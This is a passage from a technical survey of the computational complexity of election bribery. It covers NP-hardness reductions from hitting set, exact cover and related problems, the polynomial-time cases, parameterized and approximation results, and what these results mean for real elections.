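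The budget is k(k − 1)/2, the number of lines in a clique of size k. After that many useful bribes, a point's candidate finishes ahead of P only if it gains at least k − 1 approvals. The bribes give these candidates k(k − 1) approvals, exactly enough for k of them, so the chosen lines must form a clique. This proves that the problem is W[1]-hard, so it is unlikely that any algorithm can limit the rapid growth in running time to the committee size and the budget.

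### Group identification

In *group identification*, each member of a group judges who in the group, including themselves, qualifies for some category, such as suitability for a task. A rule then uses these judgments to decide whom to accept, rather than to choose a single winner. A *consent rule* has two quotas, s and t, both counting the person being judged. It accepts people who consider themselves qualified if at least s members agree, and rejects people who consider themselves unqualified if at least t members agree. A constructive briber wants certain people accepted, and a destructive briber wants certain people rejected.

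Constructive and destructive bribery are equivalent under consent rules. Reversing every judgement and swapping the rule's thresholds, s and t, makes it accept exactly the people it previously rejected. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification*, use this exchange to carry results from one problem to the other. Neither problem is easier in general, and both are NP-complete.

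Junker (2022), in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification*, corrects an earlier claim that the constructive problem is easy when t = 1. The claim holds only if s is a fixed constant. Junker's proof uses exact cover, but the same construction works with hitting set. For the running example, it has one person for each set and one for each element. The four people for the sets judge themselves and one another qualified. Each element's person judges a set's person qualified unless the set contains that element.

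Each set's person then has six favourable judgements, four from the people for the sets and two from the people for the elements outside the set. With s = 7 and t = 1, each needs one more to be accepted. Bribing the people for a and b to judge everyone qualified gets all four accepted. One bribe is never enough, and bribing the people for the sets doesn't help, since they already support one another.

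After the exchange, s = 1 and t = 7, and the briber wants the same four people rejected. Each has six unfavourable judgements and needs a seventh, which the people for a and b can again supply. With s = q + r − 1, the construction works for any instance whose sets all have two members, so it proves both problems NP-hard.

A destructive problem can be easy even with several targets. Another rule first accepts everyone who considers themselves qualified, then repeatedly adds anyone whom an accepted person considers qualified. If the briber pays for each changed judgement, getting a group of people accepted is NP-complete, and Junker notes that the proof uses set cover. Getting a group rejected is in P, because the briber only has to break every chain of favourable judgements that leads to a target, and a minimum-cut algorithm finds the cheapest way to do this for all targets at once.

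### What a covering reduction needs

One way to test whether a reduction from hitting set can work for a destructive problem is to fix the rival who is to overtake P and check whether success depends on a single total, to which each bribed voter contributes a fixed amount. If it does, the problem is easy when the numbers are small, as it is under approval voting and Borda. Trying every rival adds only a polynomial factor to the running time.

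A covering reduction needs a condition for each set, and these conditions must remain after the rival is fixed. In the second-chance mode, and in the earlier proof for adding candidates under plurality, the conditions come from P's own support, because the briber must cut off the votes attached to every set. Under maximin, they come from the rival's comparisons with other candidates. In committee elections and group identification, they can come from a list of people to exclude.

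The bribes must also overlap, so that one bribe can help meet several conditions, and the reduction must keep every other candidate too far behind to overtake P. A constructive proof can sometimes ignore a third candidate who might beat P, since that would not help P\*. In a destructive proof, any such candidate gives the briber another way to succeed.

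## Election rules and prices that make bribery easy

Reductions from hitting set work because one bribe can help against several rivals at once, and finding the best combination of such bribes is hard. Certain changes to the ballots, the prices or the size of the election remove this difficulty and allow a polynomial-time algorithm.

### One vote per ballot

Under plurality, a ballot counts for one candidate, so a bribe takes a vote from only one rival. Faliszewski and colleagues solve the basic problem with a greedy algorithm. While P\* is not a winner and some budget remains, the algorithm picks any current winner and bribes one of that candidate's voters to switch to P\*.

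To see why this works, suppose a successful bribery takes no votes from the current leader. P\* must then reach the leader's full total. No other rival started with more votes than that, so the briber can pay one of the leader's voters in place of one of the bribed voters and still succeed.

In the approval election for the running example with K = 2, the four rivals had 4 approvals each and P\* had 1. Two bribes were enough because the voters for a and b together approved all four rivals. Suppose the candidates have the same totals under plurality. Two bribes take P\* to 3 votes but leave at least two rivals with 4. Three bribes take P\* to 4, which is enough for a tie no matter which rivals' voters the briber buys.

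The greedy algorithm can fail when voters have different prices, because the leader's voters may be too expensive. Faliszewski and colleagues instead try every possible final score s for P\*. For each rival with more than s votes, the briber buys that rival's cheapest voters until the rival is down to s. If P\* is then short of s, the briber buys the cheapest remaining voters.

A similar method works when voters have different weights but equal prices, except that it buys the heaviest voters instead of the cheapest. Buying the heaviest voter in the whole election does not always work. Suppose one rival has two voters of weight 4, another has one voter of weight 5, and P\* has one voter of weight 2. Buying the voter of weight 5 leaves P\* behind by 8 to 7, while buying a voter of weight 4 gives P\* 6 and the rivals 4 and 5. Plurality bribery becomes NP-complete only when voters differ in both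 price and weight.

The basic problem also stays easy if the briber, to avoid suspicion, never asks anyone to vote for P\*. Votes must then move from rivals who are ahead of P\* to rivals who are behind. If P\* has 5 votes and the rivals have 8, 4 and 1, the leader must lose three votes, and the other two can together gain up to five without overtaking P\*. This takes three bribes, compared with two if the voters may switch to P\*. Prices don't make the problem hard either, because the briber buys the cheapest voters of each candidate who is ahead.

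### Two or three approvals per ballot

In the reduction to approval bribery, an element voter approves one rival for each set that contains the element. Under 2-approval, an element could therefore belong to at most two sets. If we draw each rival as a point and each element voter as a line between two points, the briber needs to choose a few lines that together touch every point.

This is the *edge cover* problem, which is in P. A collection of lines that share no endpoints is a *matching*, and polynomial-time algorithms can find the largest one. The smallest edge cover has as many lines as there are points, minus the number of lines in the largest matching. Removing S3 and d from the running example leaves the points R1, R2 and R4, joined in a triangle by the lines for a, b and c, so the smallest edge cover has 3 − 1 = 2 lines.

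Hitting set is NP-complete when elements may belong to three sets, because vertex cover is NP-hard even when each vertex has three neighbours. The bribery problem also becomes hard at three, since it is in P for 2-approval and NP-complete for 3-approval and above.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023) showed in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery* that bribery under 2-approval remains easy when voters have prices. Their method tries every final score s for P\* and builds a graph whose points are the candidates. Each of the n original ballots is a line between the two candidates it approves, with the voter's price as its weight. Another n lines of weight zero between each pair of candidates represent the ballots the briber can dictate.

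The algorithm chooses n of these lines as the final ballots. P\* must be on exactly s of them, and each rival on at most s. Choosing an original line means not bribing that voter, so the algorithm maximises the total weight, which is the money the briber saves. An extra point takes up the approvals that the rivals could still receive, which turns the task into a weighted matching problem, solvable in polynomial time. The bribery is affordable if the briber saves at least the sum of all prices minus the budget.

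Under *k-veto*, each voter vetoes the k candidates at the bottom of the ballot, and whoever has the fewest vetoes wins. Without prices, the briber only needs to bribe voters who veto P\*, because withdrawing such a voter's vetoes removes one from P\* as well as one from each rival the voter vetoed, so P\* does not fall behind them. Under 3-veto, each of these voters vetoes two rivals and can again be represented as a line in a graph. The problem becomes NP-complete under 4-veto, where each of them vetoes three rivals.

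With prices, it can be better to pay someone who does not veto P\*. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give an example under 2-veto with three rivals, here called x, y and z, and a budget of 3:

| Candidates vetoed | Number of voters | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 1 |
| y and z | 2 | 1 |
| y and P\* | 2 | 1 |
| z and P\* | 4 | 2 |

P\* starts with 6 vetoes and x with 1. The budget covers at most two of the voters who veto P\*. Bribing only those two lowers P\* to 4 vetoes but leaves x with at most 3, so x still beats P\*. If the briber instead buys both voters who veto y and P\*, plus one who vetoes y and z, and has all three veto x and y, then P\* and x have 4 vetoes each, y and z have 5 each, and P\* wins.

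Under 2-veto, voters who don't veto P\* veto two rivals, so matching still solves the problem. Under 3-veto, they veto three, and the priced problem is NP-complete. The proof reduces from exact cover by 3-sets and sets the price of every padding voter at one more than the budget, so the briber can't afford any of them. Basic bribery has no prices, so a proof for it can't rule out these bribes as simply.

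| Rule | Without prices | With prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1-approval (plurality), 2-approval | In P | In P |
| 3-approval and above | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| 1-veto, 2-veto | In P | In P |
| 3-veto | In P | NP-complete |
| 4-veto and above | NP-complete | NP-complete |

In 2016, Bredereck and Talmon published a proof that priced bribery under 2-veto is NP-complete. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra later found a no-instance that the reduction maps to a yes-instance, because the constructed graph has a solution that combines edges in a way the proof did not consider. Bredereck and Talmon confirmed the error.

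### Paying for single approvals

In the approval election, one bribe to the voter for a removes approvals from R1, R2 and R3. Faliszewski and colleagues also consider a briber who pays separately for each approval added or deleted. In their example, links between web pages count as votes, and asking a webmaster to change one link is easier than asking for a complete redesign.

This version is in P, even if every possible change on every ballot has its own price. For each number of approvals that the briber might buy for P\*, the algorithm chooses the cheapest ones, which fixes the final score of P\*. Each rival above that score must lose the difference, so the algorithm chooses the cheapest deletions. It can handle the rivals one at a time because deleting a's approval of R1 leaves a's approvals of R2 and R3 in place.

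In the running example with K = 2, P\* has 1 approval and each rival has 4. If the briber buys j approvals for P\*, each rival must lose 3 − j. At one unit per change, the total cost is

j + 4(3 − j) = 12 − 3j,

which is lowest at j = 3, where the briber pays 3 units and deletes nothing. If adding an approval for P\* costs 5 units instead, the total is 12 + j, and it is cheapest to add none and delete three approvals from each rival. Neither calculation depends on which elements belong to which sets.

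The problem stays in P if voters also have weights, provided that either the prices or the weights are small numbers.

### Winning seats without second chances

Bredereck and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for the top-choice mode, where votes do not transfer. It decides whether K bribes are enough to give P\* a desired number of seats in a single district. Under first-past-the-post, the algorithm repeatedly moves a vote from the leading party to P\*, as under plurality.

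The D'Hondt method requires more work. Suppose P\* wants ℓ of the κ seats. Moving all K votes to P\* is at least as good as any other use of the budget, so the algorithm only has to choose which parties lose them. This fixes the final total of P\*, and dividing that total by ℓ gives the number with which P\* competes for its ℓ-th seat. For each rival, the algorithm counts the seats that the rival wins with numbers larger than this one, and calculates how many votes the rival would have to lose to win one seat fewer, two fewer and so on. A rival that falls below the threshold wins no seats.

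The algorithm then goes through the rivals one by one and records the fewest votes that must be removed to reduce their combined seats to each possible total. P\* can get its ℓ seats if removing at most K votes leaves the rivals with at most κ − ℓ seats ahead of it.

In the earlier example with 2,052 voters and six seats, party 4 has 178 votes and no seat under D'Hondt. With 79 more votes it would have 257, and the other parties would compare with it as follows:

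| Party | Votes | Seats won ahead of party 4 | Votes it must lose to win one seat fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,104 | 4 | 76 |
| 2 | 363 | 1 | 106 |
| 3 | 355 | 1 | 98 |

The rivals would take all six seats, so one of them has to lose a seat. With a budget of 79, taking 76 votes from party 1 is enough, and the other three votes can come from anywhere. A budget of 78 fails because party 4 would have only 256 votes, and party 1 would then have to lose 80, which is more than the budget allows.

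The costs in the last column are independent because taking votes from one party leaves the other rivals' totals unchanged. With transfers, the costs would depend on one another. Under the largest-remainder method, when a party falls below the threshold, the number of votes that count changes, and so does every party's share. The algorithm therefore pushes the smallest parties below the threshold one at a time and recalculates after each.

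### Winning the most seats across several districts

Bribery remains easy with several districts if P\* only needs a certain total number of seats. The algorithm computes the cost of winning each possible number of seats in each district, then combines the districts as in a knapsack problem. But if P\* must win more seats than every other party, the problem with several districts is NP-complete under all these methods, although it is in P for a single district.

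For D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder, Bredereck and colleagues reduce from the same special case of hitting set, vertex cover on graphs where every point has three neighbours. Each line of the graph becomes a party, and each point becomes a district with three seats. The parties for the point's three lines have 10 votes each there, as do ten dummy parties, and P\* has 7. Ties favour P\* first and the lines' parties second, so those three parties start with one seat each.

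The briber can win a seat for P\* by moving one vote to it from each of these three parties. P\* then has 10 votes and they have 9 each, so P\* takes one seat and dummy parties take the other two. Three rivals each lose a seat when P\* gains one, just as several rivals lose approvals when the briber bribes one element voter.

The reduction sets the budget at 3k votes to test whether k points can touch every line. Extra districts with safe seats bring each line's party up to k seats and give another party k − 1. P\* needs k seats to beat that other party, which takes the whole budget. It also needs every line's party to lose at least one seat, so the k chosen districts must correspond to points that touch every line. For example, if the graph has four points, all joined to each other, and k = 3, P\* can win a seat in any three of the four districts. Every line's party then falls from three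 seats to two or fewer.

The proof for first-past-the-post reduces from bin packing. Each bin becomes a party, and each number u becomes a district with u seats, which P wins by 2u votes over every bin's party. Moving u votes from P to one of these parties creates a tie, which gives that party all u seats. P\* has a fixed number of safe seats and cannot win any of these districts. To put P\* in first place, the briber must take every one of these districts from P without giving any bin's party more seats than its bin's size.

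With three bins of size 4 and the numbers 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the briber can give the four-seat district to one party and two of the smaller districts to each of the others. With three bins of size 6 and the numbers 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, one party would have to take two four-seat districts and would overtake P\*. In this proof, the problem is hard because the briber must give P's seats to other parties without making any of them too strong, not because the bribes overlap.

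### Few bribes or few candidates

Trying every group of K voters takes polynomial time if K is fixed, because the number of groups grows roughly as n^K for n voters. The running example, an approval election with 13 voters and K = 2, has only 78 pairs to try. This method works only under rules that make manipulation by a small group easy, such as approval voting.

A fixed number of candidates also makes the problem easy. In the reduction to approval bribery, there is one rival for each set, so limiting the candidates limits the sets. Elements that belong to the same sets are interchangeable, so there is no reason to pick two of them for a hitting set. With four sets, for example, there are only 15 kinds of useful element, and so at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations to check, no matter how many elements the instance has.

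Under a scoring rule with m candidates, voters can cast only m! different ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues' algorithm for priced voters groups voters by ballot, then tries every choice of how many to bribe from each group and how many of the bribed voters should cast each possible ballot. The briber always buys the cheapest members of a group. There are at most n^(2·m!) combinations, which is polynomial for fixed m but grows from n¹² for three candidates to n⁴⁸ for four.

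For voters without prices, they also express the problem as an integer program. It has one variable for each pair of rankings, which records how many voters switch from the first ranking to the second. The constraints state that:

- no variable is negative;
- the voters who start with a given ranking add up to the right number;
- at most K voters change their ballots;
- no candidate ends with more points than P\*.

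The integer linear program has 36 variables with three candidates and 576 with four. Hendrik Lenstra's algorithm solves such programs in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed. This works even if the input lists only how many voters have each ranking, so the electorate can be very large. But Faliszewski and colleagues note that the constant factor in the algorithm's running time is too large for practical use.

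Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve bribery for every scoring rule in time polynomial in both the number of candidates, m, and the number of voters, because such an algorithm would also solve bribery under 3-approval, which is NP-hard.

### Divisible voters

*Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of candidates but replaces individual voters with a continuum. Each group in the electorate shares one ballot and one set of prices, and the briber can change the votes of any fraction of a group.

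For example, a hitting set for {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} needs two elements, because no single element is in all three sets. If fractions are allowed, half of each element is enough, because the two halves in each set add up to one. The total is then 1.5 elements.

The same saving appears in ordinary elections with duplicate voters. Suppose there are two identical voters for each of a, b and c, and padding voters and supporters bring each of the three rivals to 8 approvals and P\* to 3. Bribing one voter from each pair takes two approvals from every rival and gives P\* three. All four candidates then have 6, so P\* wins with three bribes, or 1.5 per copy of the instance. Koutecký and colleagues describe the continuum as the limit of ever larger electorates with the same proportions of each type of voter.

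Under approval voting, the continuous problem is a small linear program with one variable for the bribed part of each group and one inequality for each rival. It can be solved in polynomial time because it has no whole-number constraints. Scoring rules are harder because a bribed voter can cast any of m! rankings, and each ranking needs its own variables. Koutecký and colleagues still prove that priced bribery is in P for every scoring rule, including Borda and 3-approval, for which the ordinary problem is NP-hard.

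The algorithm does not need to write out all the variables. The program has only one constraint for each group of voters and one for each rival, so the algorithm just needs a fast way to find the most useful ranking to add. At each stage, every rival has a weight that measures how much reducing that rival's score would help. The best ranking puts P\* first and the other candidates in order of increasing weight, so the algorithm can find it by sorting. With τ groups and m candidates, some optimal bribery uses at most τ + m − 1 combinations of a group and a final ballot.

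Some problems stay hard even when voters are divisible. Under the Kemeny and Slater rules, determining the winner is already hard, and duplicating the voters doesn't change who wins. It is not known whether priced bribery under Bucklin voting becomes easy.

*Swap bribery*, where the briber pays for each pair of candidates whose order changes on a ballot, can also remain hard. If the price can depend on the pair, the continuous problem is NP-hard under Borda. Under k-approval, it is in P for each fixed k, but the degree of the polynomial grows with k, and Koutecký and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable. If the price is instead the sum of two amounts, each determined only by one candidate's original position, the problem is in P for every k. The same version with indivisible voters is NP-complete for every fixed k of at least 2.

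The hardness proof for Borda needs only one group of voters whom the briber can influence, all with the same ballot and prices. Choosing whom to bribe is therefore trivial, and the hard part is choosing the new ballots. Under approval voting, the new ballots were easy to choose and the hard part was choosing whom to bribe.

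## Choosing the problem to reduce from, and what else the reduction proves

Hitting set is one of several problems that researchers reduce from to prove bribery hard, and it was not the first. Faliszewski and colleagues reduced from Partition for elections with weighted voters and from exact cover by 3-sets for elections without weights. The choice of problem matters because a reduction can prove more than NP-hardness. A reduction from hitting set may also show that bribery stays hard when the budget is small, or that the cost of the cheapest bribery is hard even to approximate.

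### Partition, for weights and prices

Plurality bribery with both weights and prices is NP-complete even for only two candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues prove this from Partition, the problem of splitting numbers into two parts with equal sums. Let the numbers add up to 2S. Each number becomes a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. All the voters support P, and the budget is S.

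P\* needs a weight of at least S to tie with P. Since every voter costs exactly as much as they weigh, the briber can buy a weight of at most S. The briber therefore succeeds only by buying voters whose weights add up to exactly S, which splits the numbers into two groups with equal sums. With the numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2, the briber has 7 units and can buy the voters of weight 5 and 2 for a tie at 7. With 4, 4 and 2, the briber has 5 units but can spend only 4, so P wins by 6 to 4.

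A covering reduction would need more candidates or parties, because something in the election has to represent the sets. Partition instead needs large numbers to be hard, because with small numbers an algorithm can list every possible subset sum. Faliszewski and colleagues likewise solve the bribery problem in polynomial time if either the weights or the prices are small. A reduction from Partition therefore does not show that bribing voters with one vote each is hard.

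Weights alone can make bribery hard if the briber may not ask anyone to vote for P\*. Suppose P\* has one voter of weight S, a rival x has voters with a total weight of 2S, and another rival y has none. P\* can win only if the briber moves a weight of exactly S from x to y. Choosing which voters to bribe is hard even with a budget large enough to bribe everyone.

For their general result on scoring rules with weighted voters, Faliszewski and colleagues needed a restricted version of Partition, much as some control proofs needed a restricted version of Hitting Set. In this version, each of the n numbers is at least 1/(n + 2) of the total. They reduce ordinary Partition to it by giving each number a partner, chosen so that any equal split separates the two, and then adding the same large constant to every number. Both halves of an equal split contain equally many numbers, so the constant does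 not change which splits are equal.

### Covering exactly once or at least once

Exact cover suits elections in which the briber cannot waste any part of a bribe, such as the approval election where t bribes had to remove 3t approvals. It also suits problems in which overlaps between sets do harm. In *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, Barr, Aumann and Kraus (2025) study a briber who wants a coalition of parties to win a certain share of the seats. They reduce from a version of exact cover in which every set has four members and every element lies in three sets.

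Each set becomes a coalition party. For n elements there are 2n voters, who all initially support the same opposition party. A party needs four votes to reach the threshold. The briber has 3n units and may only move coalition parties up the ballots, at one unit per place. Each element has one voter, whose ballot lists the opposition party followed immediately by the three parties whose sets contain that element. The other n voters rank the coalition so low that the briber cannot afford to win any of them over.

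The coalition needs half of the votes that count, so all n element voters must support coalition parties that reach the threshold. A coalition party can attract only the voters for its own four elements, and it needs all four. If the briber uses both {1, 2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, the voter for element 4 can support only one of the two parties. The other gets three votes and misses the threshold, so those votes don't count. In a reduction from hitting set, such an overlap would be harmless.

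*Dominating set* is useful when a single choice can satisfy a voter. It is the special case of hitting set in which each set consists of a vertex of a graph and its neighbours. In *Coalition Tactics*, Barr and colleagues use it for the problem of a chair who adds parties to a coalition. Each vertex has a party and a voter, and the voter prefers the parties of that vertex and its neighbours to the opposition. The coalition gains the voter's support if any of those parties runs, and it needs the support of all these voters.

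For a chair who deletes opposition parties, the reduction is from clique instead. Each line of the graph has a voter who ranks the parties for its two endpoints above the coalition, so the coalition gains that vote only if the chair deletes both. In the running example, the graph is a triangle on a, b and c, with d attached to a. Adding the party for a wins the voters for all four points, because b, c and d are neighbours of a. Deleting only the party for a wins no votes, but deleting the parties for a, b and c wins three, one for each side of the triangle.

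Prices can also suggest a problem to reduce from. Barr, Aumann and Kraus prove that swap bribery for a coalition under Borda without a threshold is NP-hard even with a single voter. They reduce from *minimum bisection*, the problem of dividing a graph's points into two equal halves with few lines between them. Each point has two coalition parties, and the budget lets the briber move both parties of half the points above the only opponent. As the second party of a chosen point moves up, it passes the first party of each point left behind. The briber pays one extra unit for each pass where a line joins the two points, so the total extra cost is the number of lines between the halves.

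| Feature of the bribery problem | Source to try | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A total must reach an exact value, and the numbers can be large | Partition | Plurality with weights and prices |
| The budget leaves no room for waste, or overlaps do harm | Exact cover | 3-approval; coalitions with a threshold |
| Each condition needs at least one bribe, and overlaps are harmless | Hitting set, set cover or dominating set | Second-chance mode |
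| Bribes achieve something only in combination | Clique | Destructive shift bribery under Copeland |
| Gains must stay within several separate limits | Bin packing | Winning the most seats across districts |
| The cost depends on which pairs of candidates change places | Minimum bisection | Swap bribery for a coalition |

The table is only a guide, since more than one source problem may work for the same target problem. For example, exact cover and hitting set both work for approval voting.

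### When the budget is small

Trying every group of K voters to bribe takes polynomial time when K is fixed, but with 1,000 voters and ten bribes there are more than 10²³ groups. An algorithm that took 2^K × n steps for n voters would need about a million steps. We cannot determine from NP-hardness alone whether such an algorithm exists.

Parameterized complexity addresses this question. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable*, or in *FPT*, if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length. Here k is a chosen parameter, such as the budget, and f can be any computable function, but the polynomial's degree must not depend on k.

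The classes *W[1]* and *W[2]* contain problems that probably have no such algorithm. In *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) define W[1] as the class of problems that reduce to clique, and W[2] as the class of problems that reduce to set cover, both parameterized by solution size. In these reductions, the new parameter must depend only on the old one. FPT lies within W[1], which lies within W[2], and most researchers believe that all three differ.

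Hitting set is W[2]-complete in K, because exchanging elements and sets turns it into set cover, which is W[2]-complete, without changing K. This holds only if the sets can be of any size. When every set has two members, an algorithm can take any set that is not yet hit and try each of its members in turn, which gives at most 2^K combinations. In the running example, the algorithm can choose a or b to hit S1. If it chooses a, only S4 remains, and either b or c hits it.

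Exact cover by 3-sets is also in FPT. If the solution has t sets, there are only 3t elements, so an algorithm can record which of their 2^(3t) subsets it can cover. A reduction that maps t to the budget therefore does not show that bribery is hard when the budget is small.

The reduction from hitting set to approval bribery works for sets of any size and maps K to a budget of K, so it also proves that approval bribery is W[2]-hard in the number of bribes. The original proof from exact cover does not show this. The second-chance mode is also W[2]-hard in the number of bribes, though Bredereck and colleagues state only NP-hardness. The result does not follow for ballots that rank at most three parties, because that version of the proof relies on sets with two members.

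Reducing from other problems can give similar results for other parameters. Bin packing is W[1]-hard in the number of bins even when the item sizes are small. The proof for constructive bribery under D'Hondt reduces from bin packing and turns bins into districts, so this bribery problem is W[1]-hard in the number of districts.

### Schulze's rule and shift bribery

Other ways of tampering with elections have published parallels, such as the hitting set proof, mentioned earlier, for adding candidates under Schulze's rule. That proof appears in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, whose main result is that bribery under this rule, though NP-hard in general, is in FPT when the parameter is the number of candidates.

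Schulze's rule compares candidates through chains of head-to-head results, where a chain is as strong as its weakest link. A candidate wins if, for every rival, some chain from the candidate to the rival is at least as strong as every chain back. The algorithm goes through every pattern that would make a candidate win, where a pattern specifies the strong chains and a weak link on every chain back. The number of patterns depends only on the number of candidates, and an integer program checks whether the briber can bring about each one.

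An algorithm of this kind is consistent with hardness for small K, because a hitting set instance with a small K can still have thousands of elements and sets, which the reductions turn into thousands of candidates or voters.

For constructive shift bribery, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues found that the choice of parameter matters a great deal:

| What is small | Borda and maximin | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
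| Total number of places P\* moves | In FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Number of voters bribed | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Budget, with one unit per place | In FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Budget, with one price per voter for any distance | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |

Under Borda, moving P\* up one place gives P\* one point and takes one point from a single rival. If P\* moves t places in total, the rivals lose t points between them. So at most t rivals can have started more than t points ahead, and the algorithm can ignore the others. For each group of these rivals and each distance P\* could move, it needs to consider only the t cheapest voters whose ballots let P\* pass exactly that group.

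The problem becomes hard if we count bribed voters instead, because P\* can pass any number of rivals on one ballot, just as one element can hit any number of sets. Earlier NP-hardness proofs for shift bribery used exact cover. Bredereck and colleagues adapted them to set cover, which they needed to prove W[2]-hardness. When each voter charges a single price for a shift of any distance, the budget in their reduction equals the size of the cover, so the problem remains hard even when the budget is small.

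### Approximating the cheapest bribery

A briber who cannot compute the cheapest bribery may accept one that costs a little more. Hitting set, however, is hard even to approximate closely. Unless P = NP, for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a hitting set within a factor of (1 − ε) ln q of the smallest one, where q is the number of sets. With a million sets, ln q is about 14.

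The reduction to approval bribery does not preserve this result, because the starting score of P\* depends on K. Suppose an instance has 100 pairwise disjoint sets, so the smallest hitting set has 100 elements. If K = 1, P\* starts two approvals behind every rival, and bribing any two element voters is enough to bring P\* level. The briber can also need more bribes than the smallest hitting set has elements. In the running example with K = 3, P\* starts four approvals behind, and the briber needs three bribes although the smallest hitting set has two elements.

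No other reduction can prove a logarithmic bound for approval voting either, unless P = NP, because a simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of bribes. Suppose P\* trails the leader by g approvals. Each bribe narrows this gap by at most two, so at least g/2 bribes are necessary. But g bribes are always enough, because at least g voters approve the leader and not P\*, and bribing g of them to approve only P\* brings P\* up to the leader's original total.

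W[2]-hardness does rule out certain more precise approximations. Suppose an algorithm came within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum in time f(1/ε) times a fixed polynomial. Running it with ε = 1/(K + 1) would determine whether K bribes are enough, since it would return fewer than K + 1 bribes whenever they are. Approval bribery would then be in FPT, so W[2] would equal FPT.

*Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) gives an approximation algorithm for shift bribery under every scoring rule. For any fixed ε > 0, it runs in polynomial time and finds a solution that costs at most 1 + ε times the cheapest one. For example, under Borda with a price of one unit per place, suppose the cheapest solution moves P\* up k places in total. P\* gains k points and the rivals lose k points between them, so fewer than 1/ε rivals can start more than (1 + ε)k points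 ahead of P\*. The algorithm finds the cheapest way to bring P\* level with or ahead of these rivals, then moves P\* up about εk more places on any ballots, which brings P\* level with or ahead of the rest.

In the second-chance mode, by contrast, the bound for hitting set does carry over, through a modified reduction. It can no longer depend on K, because the minimum number of bribes is now the unknown, so we give P one more first place than P\* instead of K more. We also give each set 2q voters instead of two, and enlarge the threshold and the other blocks to match. P then leads by 2q² + 1 votes.

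If h elements hit every set, lifting their parties over the threshold closes the gap by 2q² + h, so P\* wins. Conversely, if a bribery with fewer than q bribes succeeds, the qualifying element parties must hit every set. If they missed one, the votes of its 2q voters would still go to P, and fewer than q bribed ballots, each worth at most two votes, could not make up for them. There are no more qualifying element parties than bribes, so the hitting set is no larger than the bribery. If a bribery uses q or more bribes, choosing one element from each of the q sets gives a hitting set that is no larger.

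The smallest bribery is therefore the same size as the smallest hitting set. In the running example, each set now has eight voters and P leads by 33 votes. Lifting a closes the gap by 25 and lifting b closes it by another 9, so two bribes are enough, but no single bribe is. Bredereck and colleagues suggest approximation algorithms for this mode as future work. The modified reduction implies, though they do not state it, that no such algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln q on these elections unless P = NP.

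For the same purpose, Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat reduce to shift bribery under Copeland from *densest k-subgraph*, the problem of choosing k vertices of a graph with as many edges as possible between them. Their reduction preserves approximation factors up to a polynomial, so a good approximation for bribery would give one for the graph problem. Researchers generally believe that the graph problem is hard to approximate even within some polynomial factor. If so, shift bribery under Copeland is too.

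## What the hardness results say about real elections

Much of this research began with the hope that computational complexity could protect elections. In the 1970s, Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates sometimes gives voters a reason to vote insincerely. Starting in 1989, Bartholdi, Orlin, Tovey and Trick suggested that even when tampering is possible, a voting rule might make it too hard to compute how to do it.

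In *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) wrote that complexity "may truly be the key" to defending elections, but recommended treating it as one of many factors in choosing a voting rule. Bredereck and colleagues make the same case for the second-chance mode, arguing that easy algorithms for the top-choice mode could give a campaign manager enormous influence and that the second-chance mode can prevent such campaigns.

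The theorem implies only that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best bribery in every second-chance election. A few bribes can still be enough to win. In the running example with K = 2, bribing two of the 70 voters wins the seat for P\*.

### Worst cases and typical elections

A problem can be NP-hard and still be easy on most of the inputs that arise in practice. Faliszewski and colleagues consider this perhaps the greatest worry about using NP-hardness as protection. For example, even finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard, but simple greedy algorithms almost always find the winner if the ballots are random and the number of voters is much larger than the square of the number of candidates. The share of elections in which they fail shrinks exponentially.

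These results depend on how the researchers assume people vote. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, point out that the most influential study of how often manipulation succeeds has every voter rank the candidates at random, independently of everyone else. Real voters do not behave like this. Real elections could also be among the rare hard ones. A proof that bribery is hard on average for some realistic distribution of ballots would answer the objection, but in 2010 Faliszewski and colleagues could only name such a proof as a goal.

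The reduction for the second-chance mode also produces unusual elections, because it needs one party for each element and each of these parties must be exactly one vote short of the threshold. A national election might have a dozen parties, so at most 2¹² = 4,096 sets of parties could qualify, and a briber can try them all.

Once the set is fixed, only a ballot's first choice and its highest-ranked qualifying party matter. With 12 parties, there are at most 42 combinations of the two. An integer program can then find the fewest bribes that give P\* the most support, using 42 variables for the voters to bribe and 42 for the ballots they cast. Standard software would probably solve a program this small, and Bredereck and colleagues suggest integer programming for studying this mode. The NP-hardness of the general problem is therefore unlikely to protect an election with so few parties.

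Hardness is more relevant when there are many candidates, as in the proposed use of voting to combine results from several search engines, where the engines are the voters and the web pages are the candidates. Tampering can also be hard with few candidates. For example, manipulation under Borda is NP-complete with only three candidates if voters have different weights.

### What the briber knows

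The standard model assumes that the briber sees every ballot in advance, which no campaign does. In discussing control, Faliszewski and colleagues argue that this assumption makes hardness results stronger, because the problem is intractable even for a fully informed attacker.

The reply is not conclusive, because giving the briber less information changes the problem and can make it easier to solve, as it does for approval bribery when people vote one after another.

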